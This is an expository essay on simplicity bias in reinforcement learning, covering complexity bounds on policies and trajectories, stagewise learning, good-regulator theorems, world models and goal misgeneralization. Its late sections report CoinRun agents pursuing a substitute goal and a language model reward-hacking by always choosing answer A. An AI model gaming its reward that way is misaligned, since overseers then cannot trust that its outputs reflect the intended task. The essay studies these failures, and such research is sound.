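On the sixteen-cell grid, a trajectory through k cells has probability 4^(−k), and k averages about 2.1, so h(τ) averages about 4.2 bits. A policy table holds 32 bits, so a run reveals about an eighth of the table on average. If the agent earned one point for leaving the corner, half of the policies would earn it and the capacity would be exactly one bit. The limit is correct but loose, and doesn't show which trajectories are common.

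To learn that, one has to record the trajectories, which neither Oller and colleagues nor Furuta and colleagues did. The return is not enough, because different trajectories can have the same return. In CartPole, for example, a run in which the pole barely moves and a run in which it sways throughout both score 200.

Valle Pérez and colleagues, and later Mingard and colleagues, measured both the frequency and the complexity of the functions that random classifier networks compute. A literature search in late 2026 found no comparable plot of trajectory probability against complexity for neural policies. The closest result is in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, where a walker's behavior became increasingly compressible during training, but that experiment didn't count how often random policies produce each sequence. In the same paper, agents trained with a compressor built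 into the objective performed better and more robustly than agents trained without one.

The missing experiment would take little computing time. Oller and colleagues ran their main study in under 20 hours on one machine. If the start state of CartPole is fixed, a 20-step run gives one of about a million strings of left and right pushes. An experimenter could draw a hundred million networks, count how often each string occurs, and compress the strings. However, the bound's unknown constants matter for strings as short as 20 bits, and an ordinary compressor can't account for the information the environment supplies. A plot with no trend would therefore not refute the conditional bound.

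### Training when many controllers fit

A trained network starts from random parameters, but training may have a bias of its own. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) studied this for problems where many controllers are perfect from the start states used in training. It examined which of these controllers training finds and whether that controller also works from other start states.

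Their theory concerns linear-quadratic control, a basic problem in control theory. The state x is a list of D numbers, which changes according to

x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t,

where u_t is the action and A and B are fixed matrices. The controller is also a matrix. We call it C, to keep K for complexity, and it chooses the action u_t = Cx_t. Each step therefore multiplies the state by A + BC. The cost of a run is the sum of the state's squared distances from zero over H steps, and effort is free. Policy gradient, which repeatedly adjusts a policy's parameters in the direction that lowers the cost fastest, starts from C = 0.

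In this setting the controller can push the state anywhere, so the best controller sends the start state x₀ to zero in a single step. That requires (A + BC)x₀ = 0 for every start state used in training. If those start states don't cover all D directions, the condition determines what C does only in the directions they cover, so infinitely many controllers have a perfect training score.

The smallest case has two dimensions, a single training start at (1, 0), and a B that passes actions on unchanged. The controller has four entries, with the first column determining how it reacts to the first number in the state and the second column how it reacts to the second. Once the first column is right, the state goes straight to zero and the second column does not affect the training score.

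Suppose A leaves the state unchanged. The agent then stays on the line through (1, 0) throughout training, and the gradient never changes the second column. After training, a run from (1, 0) goes to zero, but a run from (0, 1) stays where it started.

Suppose that A swaps the two numbers. Before any training, the system itself carries the state from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and back. The cost then depends on what the controller does at (0, 1), so the gradient changes both columns. With H = 2 and the learning rate that Razin and colleagues use in their proof, one update gives a perfect training score. By our calculation, the new controller cancels all of the motion from (1, 0) and half of the motion from (0, 1). With H = 18, it cancels 90% of the motion from (0, 1), and this share approaches 100% as H grows.

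Razin and colleagues prove general versions of both results. The learned controller does nothing in directions that the agent never visits during training. In systems that pass each number in the state on to the next position, as the swap does, the controller also learns to handle start states it never trained on, and it handles them better when runs are longer.

For a randomly drawn A, they prove that a single training step helps, on average, from unseen start states. The guaranteed improvement is tiny because the proof needs an extremely small learning rate. For five dimensions and five steps, we calculate that it is at most one part in 65 billion. In their experiments at that size, full training gave a substantial improvement, though often a smaller one than in the system that passes the numbers along.

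Training does not find the controller with the smallest weights. In linear regression, gradient descent from zero finds the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the minimum-norm solution. Researchers often treat this as a preference for simple solutions. In the control problem, the minimum-norm controller is the one that does nothing in the unseen directions. In the swapping example with H = 2, its squared weights sum to 1, while the learned controller's sum to 1.25.

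The controller that works from every start state has a sum of 2, the largest of the three, but anyone who knows the system can describe it very briefly as "cancel whatever the system does". Small weights and short descriptions are therefore different kinds of simplicity, and selecting for one or the other leads to different controllers here. Razin and colleagues leave open whether policy gradient minimizes some other measure of complexity.

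Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in two nonlinear problems with neural controllers, balancing a pendulum upright and making a simulated quadcopter hover at a target. An untrained network produces almost no output, so at first the pendulum and the quadcopter fall through lower states. After training, the controllers worked nearly perfectly from lower start states not used in training. This success was not inevitable, because by changing the training objective they also produced controllers that did well from the training states but badly from the new ones.

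In these experiments, a controller's behavior in a new situation depended on which states the system visited during training. The linear systems that generalized and those that didn't had the same kind of controller, starting parameters and cost rule. They therefore had the same parameter-function map, so the map can't explain why only some of them generalized.

### The policy chooses its own data

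Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that training a classifier samples roughly uniformly from the parameter settings that fit the training data. Those data are fixed in advance, so the set of parameter settings that fit them is fixed too. An agent, however, collects its data by running its current policy, so each update to the policy changes the trajectories and therefore the data for the next update. In the swapping example, the state goes directly from (1, 0) to zero after the first update. The agent never visits (0, 1) again, so the controller learns to cancel only half of the motion from that state.

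Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, isolated the effect of this feedback by training two identical recurrent networks, with the same initial weights, to push a mass to a target position. One learned by policy gradient, and its outputs moved the mass, which changed what it observed next. The other learned to imitate a finished controller's responses to random noise, so its outputs had no effect on its inputs.

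The two networks were similar at the start and end of training but differed greatly in between. Partway through, the imitator became much worse at controlling the mass, then recovered with only a minor improvement in its imitation score. Small imitation errors can thus have large consequences once the network's outputs affect its inputs.

The network that controlled the mass learned in three stages. It first learned to push against the mass's position. But it couldn't observe the mass's speed, so the mass overshot and swung more widely each time. In a simplified version of the problem, each step multiplies the size of the swing by √(1 + |σ|), where |σ| is the strength of the push, so any push makes the swings grow. A long plateau followed, which ended when the network had learned to infer the speed and the motion became stable. After that, the network only refined its control. Ger and Barak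 could account for these stages by analyzing the network and the mass as one system, but not by analyzing the network alone.

Both networks ended up near the same solution, so the experiment is evidence more about the policies learned during training than about the final policy. Those intermediate policies matter whenever training stops early, and the first one, "push against the position", was also roughly the simplest useful policy.

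### Simple policies first

Singular learning theory, which Watanabe developed for Bayesian statistics, gives a mathematical reason why simple solutions might come first. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every parameter setting and revises these probabilities as data arrive. In a neural network, many settings compute the same function, so a good solution can occupy a large volume of parameter space. The volume of settings within ε of a solution's performance shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient, so a solution with a lower λ occupies more volume. If no two nearby settings computed the same function, λ would normally be half the number of parameters. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that λ is lower when a whole curve or surface of settings is equally good.

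Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory to agents. They replaced prediction error with regret G, the difference between the best possible expected return and the policy's own. After n trajectories, the total probability of the settings around a solution is proportional to about e^(−F), where

F = nG + λ log n.

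The solution with the lowest F dominates. Suppose one policy has lower regret and another has a lower λ. When n is small, the simpler policy can dominate even though it performs worse, because the difference in λ can outweigh the difference in regret. Since n grows faster than log n, the policy with lower regret eventually dominates, once n/log n exceeds the difference in λ divided by the difference in regret.

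In one experiment, a mouse looked for cheese in an 11 × 11 grid. In 40% of episodes the cheese was in the top left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The mouse's policy was a network with 15 convolutional layers, trained by policy gradient. The mouse typically settled on three policies in turn, with fairly sudden changes between them. At first it moved up or left with equal probability, regardless of what it observed. Then it headed for the top left corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese wherever it was.

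Regret fell and λ rose at each change. Averaged over 25 training runs, the estimates of λ were about 28 for the first policy, 126 for the corner-seeking policy and 329 for the cheese-seeking policy. If the first two policies differed in regret by 0.1 (our figure, for illustration), a Bayesian learner would switch from the first to the second after about 8,900 trajectories. If they differed by 0.01, it would switch after about 114,000.

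This is the most direct evidence so far that reinforcement learning passes through simpler policies on the way to better ones. Stopping training midway would leave an agent that seeks the corner, and Elliott and colleagues suggest that this explains some cases of agents learning the wrong goal.

The theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner, and nobody has proved that gradient descent behaves like one. *Math for AI safety* calls this a central open question. The main theorem also assumes that no run can beat the best expected return from its start state, which mostly restricts the theorem to deterministic environments. The evidence comes from one small gridworld.

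The coefficient also doesn't measure a policy's Kolmogorov complexity, K(π). In the last stage of training, the estimates of λ slowly fell even though the policy hardly changed. K(π) can't fall unless π changes, so λ partly reflects how the network encodes the policy. λ also depends on the environment, because regret does. The same parameters can have one λ where the cheese is usually in the corner and another where it rarely is. Estimates of λ for agents trained under different conditions are therefore comparable only if they use the same regret function, much as the constant b in the simplicity-bias bound is comparable only within one environment.

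The environment also determined which simple policies appeared. When the cheese was always in the corner during training, the mouse learned to go to the corner and never learned to look elsewhere. When the cheese was equally likely to be anywhere, training did not favor the corner, so the corner-seeking stage did not occur. It was also absent in some mixed cases where the agent discounted later rewards only slightly.

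### Random search near a trained network

Random sampling of large pretrained models can start from the trained weights. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports an experiment that added random noise to the weights of language models and tested the altered copies on particular tasks. Copies that did better at a task were common among the altered copies of large, well-pretrained models, but so rare among those of small models that finding them required a method such as gradient descent. Selecting the best copies from many random ones and combining their answers by vote was competitive with standard reinforcement learning methods.

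Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, dispute the explanation. They left the model's weights unchanged and added random constants to the scores it gives to possible next tokens. On most reasoning tasks, this worked at least as well as altering the weights. Their analysis indicates that small changes to the weights act mainly by shifting these scores. If so, the improvement comes from generating varied answers, selecting the best variants and voting, and is not evidence that the surrounding parameter space is full of specialists.

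Neither paper tests whether the random copies favor simple behavior. If we apply the crude bound to them, the random input is the noise, and the map adds that noise to one particular set of trained weights, so the description of the map has to include those weights. For a network with random initial parameters, K(f) was small and only K(E) could grow without limit. For a pretrained model, K(f) can be enormous too, which by our derivation makes the crude bound vacuous even for short text replies. The conditional bound still holds, but it only limits how complex the change in behavior is likely to be for someone who already has the trained model.

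## Why simple goals, simple policies and simple behavior can come apart

Herbert Simon, in *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), describes an ant crossing a beach. The ant heads roughly toward its nest, but it climbs steep slopes at an angle and goes around pebbles as it meets them, so its path is irregular and hard to describe. Simon argues that this complexity comes from the beach. A machine of the same size with a few rules, such as "if a slope is too steep, climb it at an angle", would leave a similar path.

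The ant therefore has a simple policy and a complex trajectory. Since K(τ|E) is at most a few bits more than K(π), nearly all of K(τ) is information about the beach. Simon adds that it doesn't matter what the ant is made of. Its cells are very complicated, but most of that complexity never affects which way it turns. Similarly, a network with a billion parameters can compute a simple policy.

The ant's goal, "get home", has a complexity too. We can use a bias toward simple policies to predict an agent's goal or behavior only if the complexities of the policy, the goal and the behavior are related, and often they are not.

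### The thermostat and the weather

A thermostat shows the opposite pattern to the ant. The weather is irregular, and the temperature of an unheated room follows it. A thermostat keeps the room close to 20 degrees, so a temperature record rounded to the nearest few degrees repeats one number all winter. This works only because the thermostat's rule controls a heater rather than an air conditioner.

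However, the irregularity has moved from the temperatures to the switch settings, which now vary with the weather because cold nights need more heating. A trajectory includes both, so K(τ) may be as high as before. Whether behavior counts as simple depends on what one records. In the table, "behavior" means the agent's position or the room's rounded temperature, without the actions.

| Policy | Recorded behavior | Example | Reason |
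|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Simple | A thermostat in changing weather | The heating cancels the weather |
| Simple | Complex | Simon's ant | The beach supplies the detail |
| Complex | Simple | A random policy table on the sixteen-cell grid that leaves the agent stuck in the corner | The agent never uses most of the table |
| Complex | Complex | A robot that replays a long, patternless dance | The policy supplies the detail |

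### Regulation as compression

It is tempting to infer from the thermostat's simple record that the thermostat must "know" something about the room. Ruffini tries to turn this inference into a theorem. The world W and the regulator R are two programs that run side by side for N steps, each reading what the other writes. The string x is the world's output and also the regulator's input. All complexities take N as given. The information that the programs share is M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R), the number of bits saved by describing them together. This gives the inequality mentioned earlier,

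K(x) ≤ K(W) + K(R) − M(W:R) + O(1).

To isolate the regulator's effect, Ruffini compares x with y, the output of the same world when the regulator sends only zeros. The difference in complexity is Δ = K(y) − K(x). For the thermostat, y is the temperature record of the unheated room, and a large Δ means the heating made the record much easier to compress.

The theorem concerns an observer who sees x and has to guess which pair of programs produced it. Before seeing x, the observer gives each pair a probability of about 2^(−K(W,R)), as if coin flips had written the programs. Afterwards,

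P((W,R)|x) ≤ C · 2^(M(W:R)−Δ),

where C is a constant. The proof starts from the fact that any pair that produces x now has a probability of about 2^(K(x)−K(W,R)). By the definition of M(W:R), one can replace K(W,R) with K(W) + K(R) − M(W:R). Finally, K(W) is at least about K(y), because anyone who has W can run it without a regulator and print y. The exponent is then M(W:R) − Δ − K(R), and Ruffini drops the last term to keep the formula simple. Ruffini concludes that a large gap makes it exponentially unlikely that the regulator shares little information with its world.

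Restoring the dropped term changes how we should read the theorem. (This point and the checks that follow are our own derivations.) Two programs can't share more bits than the shorter one contains, so M(W:R) − K(R) is never much above zero. With the term restored, every pair therefore has a probability of at most about 2^(−Δ), however much its programs share. This means the penalty for a large gap is a penalty for a complex world. Shared information can offset only the separate penalty for the regulator's description length, which is almost zero when the regulator is very short.

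For example, suppose W contains a patternless weather record of N bits. If the regulator's first signal is 1, a window closes and the world outputs only zeros. Otherwise the window stays open and the world outputs the weather record. The regulator "always send 1" is a few bits long, so it shares at most a few bits with the world, yet the gap is about N bits.

Ruffini's appendix uses almost the same world to prove that a simple output doesn't require shared information. In that version, a run of zeros triggers the simple output. A switched-off regulator sends zeros too, so it also triggers it, and the gap is zero. If the trigger is changed to a 1, the gap is about N bits and there is still no significant shared information.

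Now suppose the world outputs a 1 whenever the regulator's signal differs from the current bit of the weather record, and a 0 when they match. To keep the output at zero, the regulator has to send the entire record. Its input is all zeros and carries no information about the record, so its program must contain the record. The gap is again about N bits, but now M(W:R) is also about N bits.

The regulator's program and its input determine its signals, so the complexity of the signals is at most K(R) + K(x) + O(1). If keeping the output simple takes a complex sequence of actions, the regulator has to contain that sequence or a way to generate it, but it doesn't need either when one simple action is enough.

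Control theory has a similar result, the internal model principle. As Ruffini summarizes it, a controller that perfectly cancels a whole class of disturbances must contain a copy of whatever generates them, such as an oscillator for a sine-wave disturbance. This holds under fairly strict assumptions, mainly for linear systems. An ordinary on/off thermostat doesn't need such a copy because it lets the room drift a little above and below the target and switches in response to these errors. Ruffini still counts the thermostat as having a very compressed model, because its rule reflects facts such as "heating raises the temperature".

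### The claim about all pairs together

Ruffini also draws a stronger conclusion from the theorem, that M(W:R) is almost certainly not far below Δ. Given x and the complexity of y, the claim is that

P(M(W:R) ≤ Δ − k) ≤ C′ · 2^(−k).

This would mean that nearly every regulator that produces a gap of 10,000 bits has to be about 10,000 bits long, because M(W:R) can't exceed K(R) by more than a constant. But the regulator "always send 1" is much shorter.

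The claim doesn't follow from the theorem, which limits the probability of each pair separately. There can be very many pairs with little shared information, and their probabilities add up. Suppose the instructions for the window and its regulator take 200 bits. Each pair then takes about N + 200 bits to describe and has a weight of about 2^(−N−200). But there are 2^N possible weather records, each with its own pair, so together the pairs have a weight of about 2^(−200), however large N is. In all of them, M(W:R) falls short of Δ by nearly N bits, so the claim would limit their total weight to about 2^(−N), which is false for large N. The claim still fails if the complexity of y is fixed, because nearly all weather records have a complexity within a few bits of N.

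A related theorem in the appendix has the same problem. It states that the total probability of all programs k bits longer than the shortest one for x falls as 2^(−k). The proof shows that there are at most a constant times 2^k such programs, each with a weight proportional to 2^(−k). Multiplying the two gives a constant bound, which does not shrink as k grows. Similarly, a random classifier can compute so many complex functions that their number offsets the low probability of each.

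The *Entropy* version of the paper (February 2026) repeats the theorem and the claim unchanged, and other work has begun to build on them. For example, *Pattern, Persist! Algorithmic Information Conservation and the Thermodynamics of Agency* (2026) cites the regulator theorem in its account of what all agents have in common. Ruffini suggests looking for a large gap across many tasks, which is stronger evidence than a large gap in one. But the regulator that closes the window produces a large gap for almost every weather record, so the test helps only if the tasks require different actions.

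Even a corrected theorem would not give the probability that a random network regulates well. Ruffini assigns probabilities to pairs of programs, one for the world and one for the regulator, so both are uncertain. In a known environment, only the agent's parameters vary. If half of all random networks send a 1 as their first signal, that half closes the window and produces the full gap, however complex the weather is. Random parameters, unlike random programs, may also almost never produce a particular simple policy.

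### Models that are only interpretations

Ruffini's paper is one of several attempts to repair a theorem that Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970 under the title *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* describes Conant and Ashby's setup as three random variables: a system, a regulator that receives an input from it, and an output that depends on both. A good regulator makes the output as predictable as possible. This does not guarantee success, since a room that is always at −10 degrees is as predictable as one that is always at 20.

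Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that Conant and Ashby's theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the regulator acts deterministically. Conant and Ashby interpret the regulator's rule as a model of the system, but that rule could be to take the same action in every state.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the good regulator theorem that covers all good regulators by using a different notion of a model. An observer chooses a set of good states, such as every state in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The controller is a good regulator if it and its environment can start in some group of good states and never leave that group. The observer can then interpret each internal state of the controller as a belief about the environment. For example, if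 the thermostat is "on" only in those states of the group where the room is below 21 degrees, "on" can stand for the belief that the room is below 21 degrees. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently with what the controller does and observes.

The theorem allows the model to be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the belief an observer assigns to it never changes. The regulator that closes the window is much closer to the doorstop than to a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues stress that the observer partly chooses the good states and the beliefs, so we learn little about how much information a controller contains from being able to describe it this way.

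### From a goal to a policy

Suppose we know the goal and want to know how complex a policy it requires. Let r be the reward rule, including any discounting and time limit, and let the environment be finite and computable, with probabilities and rewards that a program can compare exactly. As in Hernández-Orallo's result about action sequences, a short program can then try every policy and print the first one with the highest expected return. Call this policy π*. The program needs only r and E, so

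K(π*) ≤ K(r) + K(E) + O(1),

and if E is supplied free,

K(π*|E) ≤ K(r) + O(1).

We derive these inequalities here. They apply to the particular policy that the program prints. Other optimal policies can be far more complex, because they can assign any action to situations the agent never reaches.

A simple goal therefore guarantees only that some optimal policy is simple given a description of the environment, E. Suppose an agent must open a safe with a patternless 100-digit code, and the display shows only how many digits the agent has entered. The goal "open the safe" takes a few bits to describe. The optimal policy contains the code, which takes about 332 bits. Given E, the policy takes only a few bits, because a program can look up the code in E's description of the safe.

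A random network has no such access. With any given parameters, it enters one particular code, so its chances of entering each of the 10^100 possible codes add up to one. If the correct code is chosen at random, the network's average chance of success is therefore exactly one in 10^100, whatever its architecture. The conditional bound on P(τ) is very loose here because the successful trajectory is simple given E. A short description given the environment does not make a policy likely when the parameters contain no information about the environment.

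A simple policy is always optimal for some simple goal. Any policy π is optimal for the rule "one point whenever you do what π would do", which is at most a constant number of bits more complex than π. But π is also optimal for many other goals, including a reward that is the same whatever the agent does, so the policy alone doesn't identify the agent's goal. Richens and colleagues note that researchers can fully determine an agent's reward from its behavior only by seeing its optimal policy in several environments. With the thermostat, an observer would have to see the same rule attached to both a heater and an air conditioner.

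### Chess and the length of a goal

An online discussion of goals and complexity shows why it matters that K ignores computing time. In the forum post *Goals and short descriptions*, Campolo (2020) proposed that having a goal means having a policy with a short description relative to the environment. For example, suppose an agent gets one point for reaching the exit of a maze and loses a little on every other square. Its reward rule stays the same length as the maze grows, while a table that lists an action for every square grows with it. Campolo accepted that a short description isn't sufficient, because the policy "always take action A" is extremely short but does nothing to ensure that the agent can keep taking action A.

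A commenter used chess to ask what should count as an agent's complexity, with made-up but plausible sizes. A test for checkmate might take 100 bytes of code, and a program that trains a network to play might take 50,000 bytes. The finished network might have a billion parameters at a byte each.

The finished network's Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 50,000 bytes, because the training program determines the network, as with AlphaZero. The commenter accepted this but had been thinking of the computation that runs while the agent plays, which uses all billion parameters.

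The commenter's measure may be more useful for predicting what networks learn. A standard network does a fixed amount of computation before each move, so it can't search the whole game. It can play well only if its parameters store much of what a search would have found. K(π*|E) is small for perfect chess, but perhaps no network of practical size can compute that policy, in which case the policy has zero probability under random parameters. Campolo's link between goals and short descriptions holds for an ideal planner with unlimited time, but it is much less informative about a network that has to answer quickly.

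### World models as stored information about the environment

Training can give a network information about its environment that random parameters lack. This information can take the form of a world model, which here means a model that predicts how the state changes after each action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) warns that researchers use the term for several things, and that a world model need not capture every aspect of an environment.

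Richens and colleagues prove that an agent competent at enough different goals must contain one. Their environments have finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, with transition probabilities that stay fixed. The agent receives a goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the workshop, then press the button", or a choice between sequences, and its depth n is the length of the longest sequence. The agent's success rate must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible rate for every goal up to depth n. Its policy then determines the probability P of each transition to within

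√(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ))).

For a transition that happens half the time and a perfect agent, the error in the estimated probability is at most about 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.007 at depth 10,001. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible one, the error at depth 101 is still at most 0.1.

The proof works by offering the agent a bet. Suppose we want to know how often pressing a button opens a door. We tell the agent to take action A or B first, then press the button 100 times. It succeeds if it took A and the door opens at most k times, or if it took B and the door opens more than k times. A competent agent picks the likelier option. We then vary k to find where its choice switches. If it switches near k = 50, the door opens about half the time.

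In experiments with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. They also prove that the result doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because these agents' policies need not contain any information about the transition probabilities.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose actions at random and to environments they can't fully observe. For random policies, the proof requires δ to be below one half and recovers a less accurate model. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

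These results put a lower limit on the complexity of a general agent's policy. The recovery procedure is a fixed program that takes the policy as input, so the model it recovers, Ê, satisfies K(Ê) ≤ K(π) + O(1), plus a few bits to specify the size of the environment and the depth of the goals. This step and the next two are ours. A short planning program with access to E can compute the best action for any goal, so the simplest optimal policy has complexity at most about K(E). A general agent's policy must therefore be at least as complex as the part of the environment that the procedure can recover from it, but need not be more complex than the whole environment.

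On the scrambled sixteen-cell grid, every transition is either certain or impossible, so a rough estimate of the transition probabilities is enough to recover the entire 256-bit table. If every cell is reachable from every other, an agent that can pursue any multi-step goal needs a policy of at least about 256 bits. An agent that only has to reach one particular cell needs at most 32 bits, two for each cell. A bias toward simple policies therefore favors the single-goal agent, unless the training tasks require a general one.

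Random parameters almost never contain a detailed world model. Let I(E:π) = K(π) − K(π|E) be the information that the policy shares with the environment. Combining this definition with the bound on policies gives

P(π) ≤ 2^(−K(π|E)−I(E:π)+K(f)+K(n)+O(1)),

where n is once more the number of bits in the parameters. Now add up the probabilities of all policies that share at least k bits with E. Here the sum causes no trouble, because the terms 2^(−K(π|E)) add up to at most 1. The total is at most 2^(−k+K(f)+K(n)+O(1)). For the building whose furniture takes 50,000 bits to describe, the chance that a random network contains an accurate map is therefore negligible. A network that does contain one got it from training. This fits the finding by Scherlis and Belrose that the volume of parameter space around a language model shrinks as it trains.

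Once a network has stored a model, specifying a policy for a new goal can take few additional bits. The inequality for optimal policies holds with Ê in place of E, so the best policy according to the model takes at most about K(r|Ê) bits beyond the model. If the model includes the safe's code, "open the safe" is enough to specify all 100 digits. The network still needs a way to turn the model into actions, and as Richens and colleagues point out, their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model but doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan.

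Simon faced the same question of where to count stored information. When he extended the ant hypothesis to people, he treated a person's memory as part of the environment the person adapts to. If we also count a world model as part of the environment, an agent with a detailed model and a short goal is about as simple as the ant, but the agent can be as complex as its world if we count the model as part of its policy.

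The stored model also affects which goals are simple. In the platform game with a coin against the right-hand wall, "go to the coin" is short if the network's model represents coins as objects. If the model represents only walls and edges, that goal must also describe what a coin looks like, so "go to the wall" is shorter. The model acts as the description language, much as the choice between Ludii and GDL determined whether Connect 4 or Breakthrough was simpler. The simpler goal could therefore differ between two networks trained on the same levels.

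## What a bias toward simple policies still predicts

Even when the crude bound on trajectories is vacuous, the bias toward simple policies remains, because it comes from the parameter-function map, which doesn't depend on the agent's environment. We can therefore ask what we can infer about behavior from the policies alone, in the training environment and in new ones.

### What a common policy guarantees

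As noted earlier, P(τ) is the sum of P(π) over all policies π that produce τ. No term in this sum is negative, so

P(τ) ≥ P(π)

for every policy π that produces τ. If one random network in 256 computes "always go right", as the pair of perceptrons did, then the trajectory of that policy has a probability of at least 1/256 in every deterministic environment. In a crowded city the trajectory might take thousands of bits to describe, and the city billions, but K(E) does not appear in the inequality.

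To use this, we have to know that the policy is common. The simplicity-bias bound can't establish that, because it gives only upper limits. We need either a proof, such as the one for perceptrons, or a count of how many networks in a large sample produce the policy.

Upper limits on the probabilities of individual policies also don't carry over to trajectories, because many policies can produce the same trajectory. Suppose one policy that walks to a wall has a probability of 2^(−20), and the bound limits each policy that walks to a coin to 2^(−30). If 2^15 different policies walk to the coin, differing only in situations the agent never reaches, their total probability can be as high as 2^(−15). The agent could then be 32 times as likely to walk to the coin as to follow that one policy to the wall.

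The same sum applies to behavior in a new environment. Suppose training picks evenly among the parameter settings that succeed in the training environment, as Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed for classifiers. The odds that the agent later does A rather than B are then

(total P(π) of successful policies that do A) / (total P(π) of successful policies that do B).

We derive this ratio here. An agent's training probably doesn't pick evenly, since each update changes the data for the next one. But the ratio shows that a simplicity bias could matter in the choice between policies that are equally successful in training but differ afterwards.

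### Smooth networks and straight paths

Smoothness is one kind of simplicity that can pass through the loop between agent and environment. A function has a Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by some distance moves its output by at most L times that distance. Adamczyk used such constants to prove the earlier result about nearly straight paths.

The lemma assumes a deterministic environment in which every step moves the state by less than δ. The policy has a Lipschitz constant L_π. The next state has a constant L_a with respect to the action and L_s = 1 with respect to the current state. If c is the agent's first action, then after t steps

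|(s_t − s₀) − ct| ≤ ½ δ L_a L_π t².

The left side is the distance between the agent and the place it would have reached by moving in a straight line at its initial speed. The proof adds up the errors from each step. At step t the agent is at most δt from its start, so its action differs from c by at most L_π δt. This difference adds at most L_a L_π δt to the error, and because L_s = 1, the error from earlier steps doesn't grow.

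Suppose a robot moves about 10 cm per step, L_a is 1, and its chosen step changes by at most 2 cm for each meter it travels. After 10 steps it has gone about a meter and is at most 10 cm off the straight line. After 100 steps the error bound is 10 meters, which is the length of the whole path, so the lemma no longer constrains the robot's direction. The calculation doesn't use K(E), because the environment enters only through δ, L_a and L_s.

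The proof also needs a condition that the lemma doesn't state: each repetition of the action c must move the state by exactly c. Without this condition, the lemma is false. In an environment where actions have no effect, all the stated assumptions hold with L_a = 0, so the error should be zero, but the agent stays at s₀ while the line moves away from it.

If the dynamics amplify differences, so that L_s is greater than 1, each step multiplies the earlier error by L_s. Adamczyk's limit then grows roughly as L_s^t. With L_s = 1.1 it allows our robot an error of more than 27 km after 100 steps, although the robot can't have traveled more than about 10 meters. Adamczyk expects the constant to be close to or below 1 in much of a practical state space. (It can't be below 1 everywhere along a straight path, by our reasoning, because the unstated condition keeps successive points the same distance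 apart.)

We can't tell from the shape of a path whether it leads anywhere useful. In a simulation, Adamczyk placed a barrier with a narrow hallway in the agent's way. Agents that kept one random network followed nearly straight lines and often missed the hallway, since a small error in direction was enough. Agents that drew a new random network at every step wandered and got through, but slowly. The most effective agents kept one network for the first few steps and then began redrawing.

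### CoinRun and the policy an agent takes with it

An agent keeps its policy when it enters a new environment, but its trajectories don't carry over, so predictions about unseen situations have to start from the policy. Goal misgeneralization is a natural test of such predictions. It occurs when an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended the reward to teach.

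The best-known example is CoinRun, a platform game with a coin against the right-hand wall. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on computer-generated levels where the coin was the only source of reward, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

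To find out what the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so its policy was closer to "move right" than to "go to the wall". The agent's critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each state, gave the highest values to states beside the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to these values. The policy and the critic had thus learned different substitutes for the coin from the same levels.

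More varied training largely fixed the problem. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that if coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level, the agent learned to collect them wherever they were. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with an agent that kept learning in levels with moved coins but received no information about reward there.

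A similar failure occurs in language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The model learned to choose answers by position. Here the learned policy is almost certainly the simpler one, since "answer A" is a constant function and working out the correct answer requires understanding the question.

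### Is "go right" simpler than "reach the coin"?

The comparison is harder in CoinRun. "Go right" is the shorter phrase, but a policy is a function from pixels to actions, and both policies have to recognize monsters and lava. To reach the coin, the agent also needs a coin detector and a way to compare the coin's position with its own. An agent that goes right needs neither of these, nor does it need a wall detector, as the permeable wall showed. By our count, "go right" is simpler by however many bits the coin detector and the position comparison take.

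The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* comes to the same conclusion by comparing "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level" with "go to the end of the level". But the first goal includes the second, so it would be longer in almost any language, and the intended goal was only to reach the coin.

Nobody appears to have measured the complexity of the two CoinRun policies. Langosco and colleagues suggested that agents may prefer goals that depend on simpler features or goals that give more frequent feedback. An agent makes progress toward the end of the level with every step to the right, while the coin gives a reward only once. Their experiments don't separate these two explanations.

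The closest measurement comes from the mouse experiment by Elliott and colleagues, where the cheese-seeking policy had a much higher local learning coefficient λ than the corner-seeking one. The mouse's observations included a separate channel that showed only the cheese, so detecting it took almost no computation. Much of the difference may come from steering toward a target that can be anywhere. A CoinRun agent would also have to find the coin among the pixels. The comparison isn't exact, because the corner-seeking mouse already passed through the cheese when it was on the way to the corner.

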